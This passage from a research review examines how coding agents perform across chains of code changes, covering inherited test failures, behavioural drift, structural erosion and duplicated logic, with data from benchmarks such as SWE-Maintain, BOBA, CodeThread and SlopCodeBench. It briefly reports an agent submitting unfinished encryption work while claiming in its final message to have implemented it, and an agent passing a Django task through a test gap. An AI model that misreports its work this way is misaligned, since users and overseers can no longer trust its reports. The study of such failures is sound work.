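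In the 38% of cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents still resolved 4.4 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when working from their own code (95% interval 1.0 to 7.7). The loss across all inherited failures was 7.6 points, so missing features and mismatched names probably explain some of it, but not all.

Each agent attempted each change only once per setting. Pan and colleagues reply that they draw conclusions only from averages, and that results from the first change show those averages vary little by chance. That is a fair defence of the averages, but it doesn't cover individual pairs. A second attempt at either example above might have gone differently.

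The short sequences are a more serious limit on the study's evidence about code debt. SWE-Maintain has only three small changes in a row, and poor structure may not get in the way until after many changes. Pan and colleagues expect agents' work to be harder to build on in longer sequences.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because the pairs in which the agent's code passed all earlier tests come from easier sequences. When agents started from the developers' code, cumulative resolution was 54.3% in these pairs and 23.7% in the rest. The comparison is still fair because both settings use the same tasks. But if agents write their most awkward code when a task is difficult, much of that code also fails a test and is excluded.

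*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports a larger effect of who wrote the code. Agents' success rates were up to 13.1 points lower when they built on agent-written code than when they built on human-written code.

### Chains of 20 requests with newer models

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) made a similar comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, with longer sequences and newer models. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 small Python projects. The median project has 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain. As in SWE-Maintain, each request begins in a new session and the agent never learns whether its code passed.

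Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with every test passing at the end of 66.7% of its chains. The rate was 53.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

To test for code debt, Cuadron and Gupta had each agent retry the earlier requests until its code passed all their tests. The agent then attempted the next request eight times starting from this code and eight times starting from the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged one point lower when agents started from their own code. The results ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and the difference was clearly more than chance only for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. The gap did not consistently widen as the number of earlier requests rose from 4 to 9 to 14.

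This result supports the finding from SWE-Maintain and removes two of the doubts about it, because the chains are longer and each comparison uses several attempts. Cuadron and Gupta also repeated the experiment with the tests of earlier requests visible to the agent. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, success rose by four or five points whether they started from agent or human code, so the gap between the two hardly changed. The selection problem remains, because between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, dropped out when the agent never produced a starting point that passed.

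For inherited failures, Cuadron and Gupta let agents continue after a mistake that nobody had pointed out. Averaged over five models, the next request then failed its own tests 18 points more often than it did after a success. Some of this is because difficult requests tend to come together. For three of the models, the researchers therefore ran the same requests from the developers' code as well:

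| Model | Failure rate from developers' code | Failure rate after the agent's own unnoticed mistake | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The inherited mistake made the next request harder for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, and probably for Fable 5, although its interval includes zero. About half of Fable 5's original 18-point gap was due to harder requests.

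The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, depending on the model, when agents repaired the mistake before moving on, and 23% to 31% of the time when they tried to repair it but couldn't. This again suggests that the mistake itself causes the later failures, though the mistakes that agents can repair may also be in easier parts of the program.

### Requests never completed and behaviour broken later

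An inherited failure can start when the agent gets a request wrong or when it later breaks behaviour that worked. The first kind was more common in Cuadron and Gupta's chains. Of 4,787 failed requests, the agent only missed the request's own requirements in 3,384, only broke something that had worked in 1,153, and did both in 250.

The behaviour that broke was usually something the agent itself had added earlier. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It checked the project's history for anything it had to preserve and found that the latest commit had introduced the decorators. It concluded that no established behaviour depended on them and redesigned them. But GPT-5.6 had made that commit itself for an earlier request, and the redesign caused two of that request's tests to fail.

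*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such regressions as uncommon. It tested ten agents on 73 tasks, each of which builds up one feature over 2 to 10 stages. Of the runs in which each stage's new behaviour worked at the end of that stage, only 7.3% finished the task with some of that behaviour broken. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents broke a passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, depending on the model.

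Task length can explain most of this difference. In Cuadron and Gupta's data, about 2.5% of requests broke something that had worked. If that rate were constant, 5% to 7% of runs would have at least one regression after two or three more requests, and about 40% would after 20 requests.

### Why agents leave the failures in place

Agents rarely fix failures left by earlier changes. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again, depending on the model. Most of these repairs came within one or two requests, and a test still failing after that usually kept failing.

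Agents seem to carry failures forward mainly because they don't notice them. Wang and colleagues examined what agents did in stages that followed a failed one, and in 94.9% of them the agent never recognised the earlier error. It recognised the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models assigned these labels, and a researcher who checked a sample of 60 agreed with 56. The agents worked in one continuous session, so losing the earlier conversation between requests can't be the whole explanation.

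Agents mostly run tests they wrote themselves, which can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Cuadron and Gupta found that 8.6% of all submitted requests failed their hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those the agent submitted after a passing test run.

An agent making a series of changes may understandably miss an old error, because the new request doesn't mention it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on errors that the request did cover. They collected 198 cases in which one agent had submitted a task as complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave another agent the original request and the unfinished work, without saying that anything was wrong. For comparison, the second agent also attempted the same task from scratch.

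Agents did much better when they started from clean code than when they continued another agent's work. On tasks involving code repositories, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate was 72.2% from clean code and 20.0% from the other agent's work. GPT-6 Sol's rates were 65.6% and 33.5%. In most of the failed attempts (59% to 88%, depending on the model), exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they started from clean code.

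Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent treats the existing work as a guide to what remains instead of checking it against the request. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started again. Agents often opened files that the first agent had wrongly left unchanged, but they edited such files in only 7% to 15% of attempts, compared with 41% to 48% when they started from clean code.

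In one case, the inherited work failed 11 hidden tests for an encryption feature. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without editing any files. It reported in its final message that it had implemented the encryption package. The same model had passed all 11 tests when it started from clean code.

The same habit would explain the failure in python_unidiff, where the agent assumed its own faulty line-splitting code was how the library handled text. GPT-6 Sol was a partial exception. In 11 of 30 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, it identified the fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it, but the repair was not enough.

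## Behaviour that the existing tests do not pin down

An agent can also hand on a problem that no test has caught. Suppose an agent rewrites the function in the invoicing tool that works out the tax on one line:

```python
# The developer's version
def line_tax(line):
    return round(line["price"] * line["tax_rate"], 2)

# The agent's version
def line_tax(line):
    return round(line["price"] * line.get("tax_rate", 0), 2)
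```

If a line has no tax rate, the developer's version stops with an error, while the agent's version assumes a rate of zero. Every line in the test suite has a tax rate, so both versions pass. This is behavioural drift, a difference in behaviour that the existing tests do not detect.

The difference may not matter until a later change. Suppose the next request is to warn the user when a tax rate is missing. An agent might catch the error and turn it into a message, which works with the developer's version. The other version raises no error, so no warning appears and the customer gets an invoice with too little tax.

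Drift isn't always a mistake. If nobody has decided what a missing tax rate means, treating it as zero could be reasonable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore distinguishes divergence from error: running two versions on the same input can show that they differ, but someone has to check the requirements before calling either version wrong.

### How much room tests leave for drift

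*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified and reran the tests to see how tightly they constrain the code. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered fix passed every test. A language model proposed most of the changes and also tried to screen out those that didn't affect behaviour, so some of the remaining ones may be harmless.

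In one of the tasks, from the web framework Django, an agent benefited from such a gap. The developers had changed how a function called `escape` formats text, and adjusted a second function, `urlize`, that has to undo the formatting. An agent called Trae changed only `escape`, and passed because no test ran the two functions together. When Li and colleagues added tests to 211 of the tasks, the success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. So gaps in the tests were far more common than patches that passed because of them.

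Tests in ordinary projects can leave even more behaviour unchecked. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which lines the tests executed in 1,877 merged pull requests by coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. Error handling had the least coverage. Tests never ran 81.0% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors, or 86.0% of the Java ones, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. Even when a test runs a line, it may not check the result.

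The tests that agents write don't necessarily cover this behaviour either. In one task in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes email. It chose a case in which the program had already seen all the messages, so the correct result was zero. The benchmark then replaced the whole function with one that always returns zero, and the test still passed. Agents in this benchmark usually tested what the code should do, and rarely what should stay unchanged.

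### How CodeThread compares human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues tested whether differences of this kind get in the way of later work, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns a single-change task into two successive ones:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of selected functions from the starting code and keep only the names and inputs.
2. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and an agent writes them again. The human version is simply the developers' original code.
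3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue.
4. The same agent then attempts that issue from each version, and the benchmark's usual hidden tests grade the result.

Both versions pass the same earlier tests, so inherited test failures can't explain a difference between them. Drift and code debt are still possible causes.

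The team drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. It tested four models, which newer ones have since replaced: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Zhipu AI's GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model attempted each issue once per version. The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when an agent started from agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that got through step 3 for all four models.

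| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points. They did equally well or better in the other four, three of which come from the two smallest benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and FeatBench. A single task is worth about 3 points in the first and 6 in the second, so none of the eight differences there amounts to more than two tasks. The evidence comes almost entirely from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where three models did clearly worse and GPT-5's scores hardly changed.

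There were 2,560 pairs of attempts across all tasks that got through step 3 for a given model, not just the shared ones. Agents solved 1,362 issues starting from human code and 1,231 starting from agent code, a loss of about five percentage points. GLM 4.7 accounts for 62 of the 131 lost issues and GPT-5 for only 5. On the shared tasks, the average loss was largest for refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does (8.2 points), and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

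### What distinguished the failures

The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 pairs. The outcome was better with human code in 64.3% of these and with agent code in the other 35.7%, which suggests that many of the differences were due to chance variation between single attempts.

To find out what separated the two groups, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature shifts the odds of an outcome, to the 405 pairs with complete data. One feature was whether the agent's first piece of code had changed how the program treats bad input or errors. A language model compared the agent's code with the developers' code to see whether it added or removed an input check, silently substituted a default (as in the tax example), or raised or caught an error differently.

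Where the agent had made such a change, the odds that only human code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If only human code would otherwise have led to success in 60% of the cases where the outcomes differed, that share would rise to 73%.

The complexity and length of the inherited code had no detectable effect, but the estimates are imprecise. For cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function, the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Human code was also more likely to win when the agent's second patch was longer on agent code than on human code. The longer patch may be a result of the agent's difficulty with the task rather than a cause of the failure.

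Together, the features explain little. The model's McFadden R² is 0.069, where 0 means the features don't improve the prediction and 1 means the prediction is perfect. The result for input and error handling is less certain than it looks, because the regression tested twelve features, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result held up when a second language model assigned the labels (odds ratio 1.70). A person who checked 50 of the original labels agreed with 48 on whether they belonged to this group, but could see the language model's answers.

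An association across many pairs doesn't show that drift caused any particular failure. So the researchers used a language model to examine 262 pairs in which only human code led to success and the agent's first code differed in more than style. In 225 of them, the difference was still fully present after the second change. The language model attributed the failing test directly to the difference in 54 of the 262 pairs (20.6%) and classified the failure as unrelated in 195 others.

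The 20.6% is therefore a share of these 262 pairs, not of all failures. Still, 54 failures is substantial next to a net loss of 131 issues. They can't simply be subtracted from the net loss, because drift may also have helped agent code in some of the pairs it won.

In one of the traced failures, from a C program, the developers' function returned zero when an operation failed, which made the calling code stop. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. The agent kept this behaviour when it made the second change, and the new tests failed.

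In a TypeScript interface, the agent added a property that disabled an option, so clicking that option no longer opened a dialog box. When the next issue required another option, the agent gave it the same property, and all nine tests failed. The agent in python_unidiff similarly reused its own faulty line-splitting code.

CodeThread's instructions may have caused some of the drift. The agent works from a description written by a language model, which the developers did not use. One published description, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, requires the agent to raise an error if two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but none of its four implementation steps includes this check. If the original function had no such check, an agent that followed the description would have introduced drift.

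### Whether newer agents preserve behaviour

Refactoring is a useful test of drift because the old code defines the correct behaviour. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up short Python programs. They then ran the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs, a technique called differential fuzzing.

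Dristi and Dwyer found that 19% to 35% of the rewritten programs, depending on the model, behaved differently from the originals. Of the 933 programs whose behaviour changed, 202 still passed all the existing tests. These 202 were about 6% of all the programs analysed. The models rewrote the code in one attempt and couldn't run anything, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

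*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on newer models. In each of its 60 tasks, an agent must make existing code faster without changing what a caller can observe. Hidden checks compare return values, errors, printed output and exit codes (the numbers a program returns to report success or failure) with those of the original, and a single mismatch counts as a failure. GPT-6 Astra preserved behaviour in 79.4% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 in 64.4%.

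Many failures were narrow. In one task, an agent rewrote a Python package for network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, but broke a few obscure rules about subnet masks, which define ranges of addresses. Wang and colleagues withheld the checks from the agents, so their results measure how often behaviour changed, not how often a project's own tests would have missed the change.

The agent preserved behaviour in 86.5% of attempts when it edited the code in its original language, and in about 57% when it had to rewrite the code in another language. Part of that gap comes from differences between the languages, but a rewrite also requires the agent to reproduce every detail, most of which an edit would leave unchanged.

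Agents can make even large edits without unintended changes in behaviour if the edits are mechanical. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated artificial programs and had agents carry out standard refactorings, such as passing a new value down through a chain of functions. The researchers checked each function on 50 random inputs. Agents, including ones running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were almost always right even when a refactoring involved 200 functions, often because they wrote a script to make the edits.

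Agents were less accurate when they had to move the logic shared by two classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it) into one place and keep the differences between them. They relied too much on similar names and had trouble separating out single-line differences. The two versions of the tax function differ by about one line.

A reviewer might spot such a difference if the commit message mentioned refactoring, but often it doesn't. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of the refactorings that agents made were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring.

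### Why CodeThread and SWE-Maintain disagree

SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss from building on agent code that passed the earlier tests. Its results for the new request are compatible with a loss of at most about four points. CodeThread found a loss of about five points, so SWE-Maintain's small sample is not enough to explain the disagreement.

The models may partly explain the difference. CodeThread tested older models, whose losses ranged from almost none for GPT-5 to nearly nine points for GLM 4.7. SWE-Maintain tested only two models, both newer. Cuadron and Gupta also tested mostly newer models, and their average loss of one point is closer to SWE-Maintain's result. The projects differ too. CodeThread's largest losses came from SWE-bench Pro, where the issues require edits to about five files on average, compared with one file for a typical change in SWE-Maintain.

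Another possible explanation is that CodeThread's second task depends more heavily on the code the agent has just written. CodeThread's two tasks are linked by design, while some later changes in SWE-Maintain are unrelated to earlier ones. But Pan and colleagues found that agents tended to do better on their own code when their earlier change had reached more of the functions that the next task needed. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the analysis was exploratory and measured where the agent had made its edits, not how the functions behaved.

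The tests are a stronger explanation, because drift causes a failure only if a later test exercises the behaviour that changed. In SWE-Maintain, reviewers confirmed that every hidden test checked something the instruction asked for. This makes the grading fairer but removes tests of unstated behaviour, which are the most likely to expose drift. CodeThread kept the benchmarks' tests as they were. In one case, the developers' function rejected a call with two lists, but the agent's function accepted it. The agent's second change was to a different function, but a test for the new issue failed because it checked for the rejection.

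The kind of work also differs. CodeThread has the agent rebuild whole functions from a description, so any detail missing from the description can get lost. In SWE-Maintain, the agent changes working code, and most of the old behaviour survives because the agent never touches it. The gap between edits and rewrites in *FrontierRefactor* fits this explanation. SWE-Maintain is closer to ordinary requests on a small program, so its result is the better guide to how much old behaviour is lost on average. CodeThread is more relevant when an agent replaces a function outright.

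An experiment could settle whether drift is responsible. It would use one set of tasks, one current model and three versions of the earlier code: the developers' version, an agent's version that passes all the existing tests, and a copy of the agent's version with only the drift repaired. Differential fuzzing could help find the differences to repair. The agent would then attempt the next request several times from each version. If it did as well from the repaired copy as from the developers' code, but worse from the unrepaired one, drift would be the cause. If it did no better from the repaired copy than from the unrepaired one, the cause would have to be something else, such as the structure of the code. Running the experiment once with rebuilt functions and once with ordinary edits would also show how much of CodeThread's loss comes from deleting the functions.

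## Complexity that collects in a few large functions

The structure of code can get worse while every test passes. Suppose one function in the invoicing tool writes the whole invoice. The quickest way to add discounts is another `if` inside that function, and the CSV export and the new rounding rule can go in the same way. Each change works, but whoever makes the next one has to follow more special cases in that function.

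### How to measure it

Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of points at which a function can branch, such as an `if` or the condition of a loop. This function has a complexity of 3:

```python
def line_total(line):
    total = line["price"]
    if line["discount"]:        # first branch
        total *= 1 - line["discount"]
    if line["tax_exempt"]:      # second branch
        return total
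    return total * (1 + line["tax_rate"])
```

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, the paper behind Snorkel AI's leaderboard, use this count to define structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity held in its most complex functions. They give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's mass grows with the square root of its line count, so a function with four times as many lines has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the program's total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10.

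Suppose the invoicing tool has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and nine functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12. The total is 228, so erosion is 120/228, or 53%. An agent then patches new features into the large function until it has a complexity of 20 and 144 lines. Its mass is now 20 × 12 = 240, the total is 348, and erosion is 69%.

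The cutoff at 10 can make erosion change abruptly. If a developer split the original large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall from 53% to zero, even if the code were no easier to follow.

### What SlopCodeBench asks of an agent

The specifications in SlopCodeBench cover only what a user or another program can observe, such as commands, inputs and outputs. The agent decides how to organise the code, and each checkpoint begins in a new session. Under the basic prompt, the agent only has to write a program that "100% solves the specification".

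In one problem, code_search, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires text searches in Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches for code with a given structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

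Orlanski and colleagues also report a core score, which requires code to pass only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. Unlike the isolated and strict scores, it leaves out tests of error handling and less obvious cases.

Of the 15 models in the paper, GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score (14.8%), with a core score of 66.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core score (67.3%) but a strict score of 9.7%. No model solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end.

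The models' average core score fell from 64.6% at a problem's first checkpoint to 35.5% at its last. Worsening code could be one reason, but the later requests may also be harder. The agents never attempted those requests from clean code, so the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs through a problem. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In the average program, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. A program needs more branches as it gains features, so these two increases are weaker evidence of decline than the rise in erosion, which means that complexity also became more concentrated.

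In code_search, one agent ended up with a 117-line function that handled every kind of search rule in a single loop. The growth was more extreme in forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass increased about 18-fold.

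The agent first used a standard Python library to read the command's options. By the last checkpoint, it had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two almost identical branches for each of seven options, one for a value after a space (`--role admin`) and one for a value after an equals sign (`--role=admin`). A short helper function could have handled all seven.

### Comparison with human projects

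Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each. In the latest versions, erosion averaged 34% and verbosity 19%, compared with 68% and 44% in the agents' programs. Popular projects were no less eroded than obscure ones. Erosion averaged 33% in projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 37% in those with at least 10,000.

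Erosion also rose about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did between sampled commits in the human projects. This comparison is less useful, because a checkpoint adds a large feature to a small program, while a typical commit changes a tiny part of a mature project and can hardly move its average. A more informative comparison is how often erosion rose over time, which was in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects, although the human developers were working on different problems. Chen and colleagues compared solutions to the same tasks, and the developers' code also scored better on the maintainability index they used.

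High erosion doesn't necessarily mean that a project is in trouble. The widely used scientific library SciPy has an erosion of 44%, and the web framework Flask has 21%.

### Newer models and higher effort

By late November 2026, newer models had not consistently reduced erosion on Snorkel AI's leaderboard:

| Model | Effort setting | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
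| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 76.0% | 48.1% | 8.16% | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 49.4% | 31.9% | 14.80% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 65.8% | 37.6% | 14.29% | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 46.7% | 24.0% | 13.27% | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 70.0% | 34.7% | 14.29% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 49.5% | 24.0% | 12.76% | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 78.9% | 39.1% | 15.31% | $1.25 |
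| GPT-6 Sol | extra high | 75.4% | 36.3% | 13.27% | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 70.1% | 22.9% | 14.80% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 55.9% | 15.8% | 16.33% | $3.87 |

At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project, but the code from every model in the table is more eroded than that average. The three models with two effort settings all produced less eroded code at the higher setting, but cost two to four times as much. The strict rate was also higher at that setting for Astra, but lower for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

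### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. One alternative prompt, "anti-slop", tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, deep nesting and long chains of conditions. Another, "plan-first", tells it to plan, write a simple solution, check the edge cases and then refactor. With either prompt, the agent receives the instructions again at every checkpoint.

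| Model | Erosion: basic | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Strict: basic | Strict: anti-slop | Strict: plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64% | 42% | 55% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 39% | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts reduced erosion substantially. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project. But most of the benefit was there from the first checkpoint, and the code usually kept getting worse after that. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt wrote code that improved between the first and last checkpoints.

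The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. After the first checkpoint, the anti-slop prompt tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages it from reorganising old code. Both prompts also warn against too many helper methods, although moving logic into helpers is the usual way to shrink a large function. A prompt to restructure the code before adding each new feature might work better.

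The cleaner code was no more correct. Across the three models, the strict score fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and the cost per checkpoint rose by about 12%. The fall is uncertain because the paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt, and one early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint in a problem. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes the GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 runs, three for each model, but doesn't name the prompts. The differences between a model's three entries therefore reflect different instructions as well as chance.

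### Whether complexity makes the next change fail

SlopCodeBench's data provide little evidence that eroded code makes the next change fail. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Orlanski and colleagues tried other cutoffs and other ways of counting length, and the strongest correlation was −0.136. The program's total length correlated more strongly with the pass rate, at −0.212, but programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may be harder anyway.

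The leaderboard shows no obvious link between erosion and strict rate either. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 entries and the second-highest strict rate. The entry with the lowest erosion, GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, has a strict rate of only 9.18%.

The paired studies, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, are better evidence. Neither found that complexity predicted when an agent would fail only on agent-written code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports an odds ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.48) for cognitive complexity, a measure that gives extra weight to nested branches.

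One result in SWE-Maintain favours simpler code. On tasks that agents had failed when starting from the developers' code, they were more likely to succeed from their own code if it was less complex relative to the developers'. When relative complexity was one standard deviation lower, the odds of success were about 2.6 times as high (interval 1.1 to 12.3). Pan and colleagues don't draw a conclusion from this, because complexity showed no such link with failures or effort. They estimated 24 such relationships, so about one could look significant by chance.

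Both studies compare code after only one or two earlier changes. The versions they compare probably differ much less in complexity than the first and last versions of forge's main function, so the results are weak evidence about badly eroded code.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, created larger differences on purpose. They had agents rewrite six codebases without changing how the code behaved. The agents made three clean codebases messier, for example by merging helper functions into the code that called them, and cleaned up three messy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the original version and ten times on the rewritten one, without being told which version it had.

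The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the 13 tasks that involved especially complex functions, the difference was 0.1 points. This is the most direct evidence that complexity doesn't stop an agent from making the next change. But with success rates above 90%, the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a disadvantage.

The harm might also take longer to appear. Cuadron and Gupta's longer chains offer some evidence against this, but their projects were small, and they did not test whether the most complex programs did worse.

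### What complex code costs an agent

Messy code can make an agent do more work even when it succeeds. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens on the cleaner versions of the code and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The token savings came from tasks that spanned several modules, where input tokens fell by 10.7%. On tasks with complex functions they rose by 1.8%, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied. Splitting a large function often spreads the same logic over more places, and the agent may have to read all of them.

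In two tasks, the agent's token use depended on how the clean-up split the code. One codebase had two functions, each a list of cases several hundred lines long, and the cleaner version divided each into about ten named helpers. The agent used 35% fewer input tokens on the cleaner version, although the files were no shorter, because it could search for the helper it needed. In the other codebase, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic as it was, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

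These savings are averages over runs that varied widely. Across ten attempts at the same task, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The cleaner version used fewer tokens in only 16 of 27 tasks, excluding six control tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship in 465 pull requests written by agents. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has problems such as complex functions, deep nesting and duplication. Four agents reviewed each pull request and a fifth made the fixes. Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% lower token use, depending on the model. This implies 22% to 35% lower token use for a typical healthy pull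 request (9.7) than for a typical unhealthy one (2.8).

The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for file size. They suggest that unhealthy code costs more because it comes in larger files, so improving the score without shrinking the files may save little. (Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.) In SlopCodeBench, too, the cost of the next checkpoint correlated more strongly with the program's length (0.50) than with erosion (0.17).

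CodeHealth may matter more for other kinds of work. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that language models wrote more effective tests for code with higher scores.

### What it costs human readers

None of these experiments had people work on the code, and people may cope less well than an agent with a 240-line function. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues summarise earlier research on human developers. In a 2022 study of 39 commercial codebases, Tornhill and Borg found that developers took considerably longer to work on files with low CodeHealth scores, and that these files had more defects. In 2023, Borg and others found that developers resolved issues more slowly when scores were low, especially if they had written little of the code themselves. A developer who takes over an agent's program has also written little of its code.

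The CodeHealth findings are the strongest reason to care about complexity even if agents can work around it. They are indirect evidence, though, because CodeHealth covers more than the concentration of complexity in large functions. Complex code also often does a difficult job, so it might take longer to change and have more defects however it was organized.

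## Several implementations of the same logic

Duplicated logic, where two or more places in the code implement the same rule, can also make a program harder to change. An exact copy repeats the text, apart from details such as comments and variable names. A near copy also has a few added, missing or altered statements. An independent rewrite does the same job with different code, so a tool that compares text will probably miss it.

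Duplicate implementations of a rule can remain in a program for years without causing trouble. The risk comes when the rule changes and somebody updates only one of them.

### How the screen and the export come to disagree

Suppose the invoicing tool shows each invoice's total on the screen, and the CSV export has to include the same total. The agent could call the existing function, but it writes its own calculation. With prices in cents and discounts left out, the two functions might look like this:

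```python
# Used by the screen
def invoice_total(lines):
    tax = sum(round_half_up(l["price"] * l["tax_rate"]) for l in lines)
    return sum(l["price"] for l in lines) + tax

# Written for the CSV export
def amount_due(rows):
    due = 0
    for row in rows:
        due += row["price"] + round_half_up(row["price"] * row["tax_rate"])
    return due
```

Both functions are correct at this point. If an invoice has three lines of €0.35 taxed at 10%, the tax on each line is 3.5 cents, which rounds up to 4, so both give €1.17.

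The third request is to round tax once per invoice. The agent finds and changes `invoice_total`. The tax is now 10.5 cents, which rounds up to 11, so the screen shows €1.16, but the export still gives €1.17.

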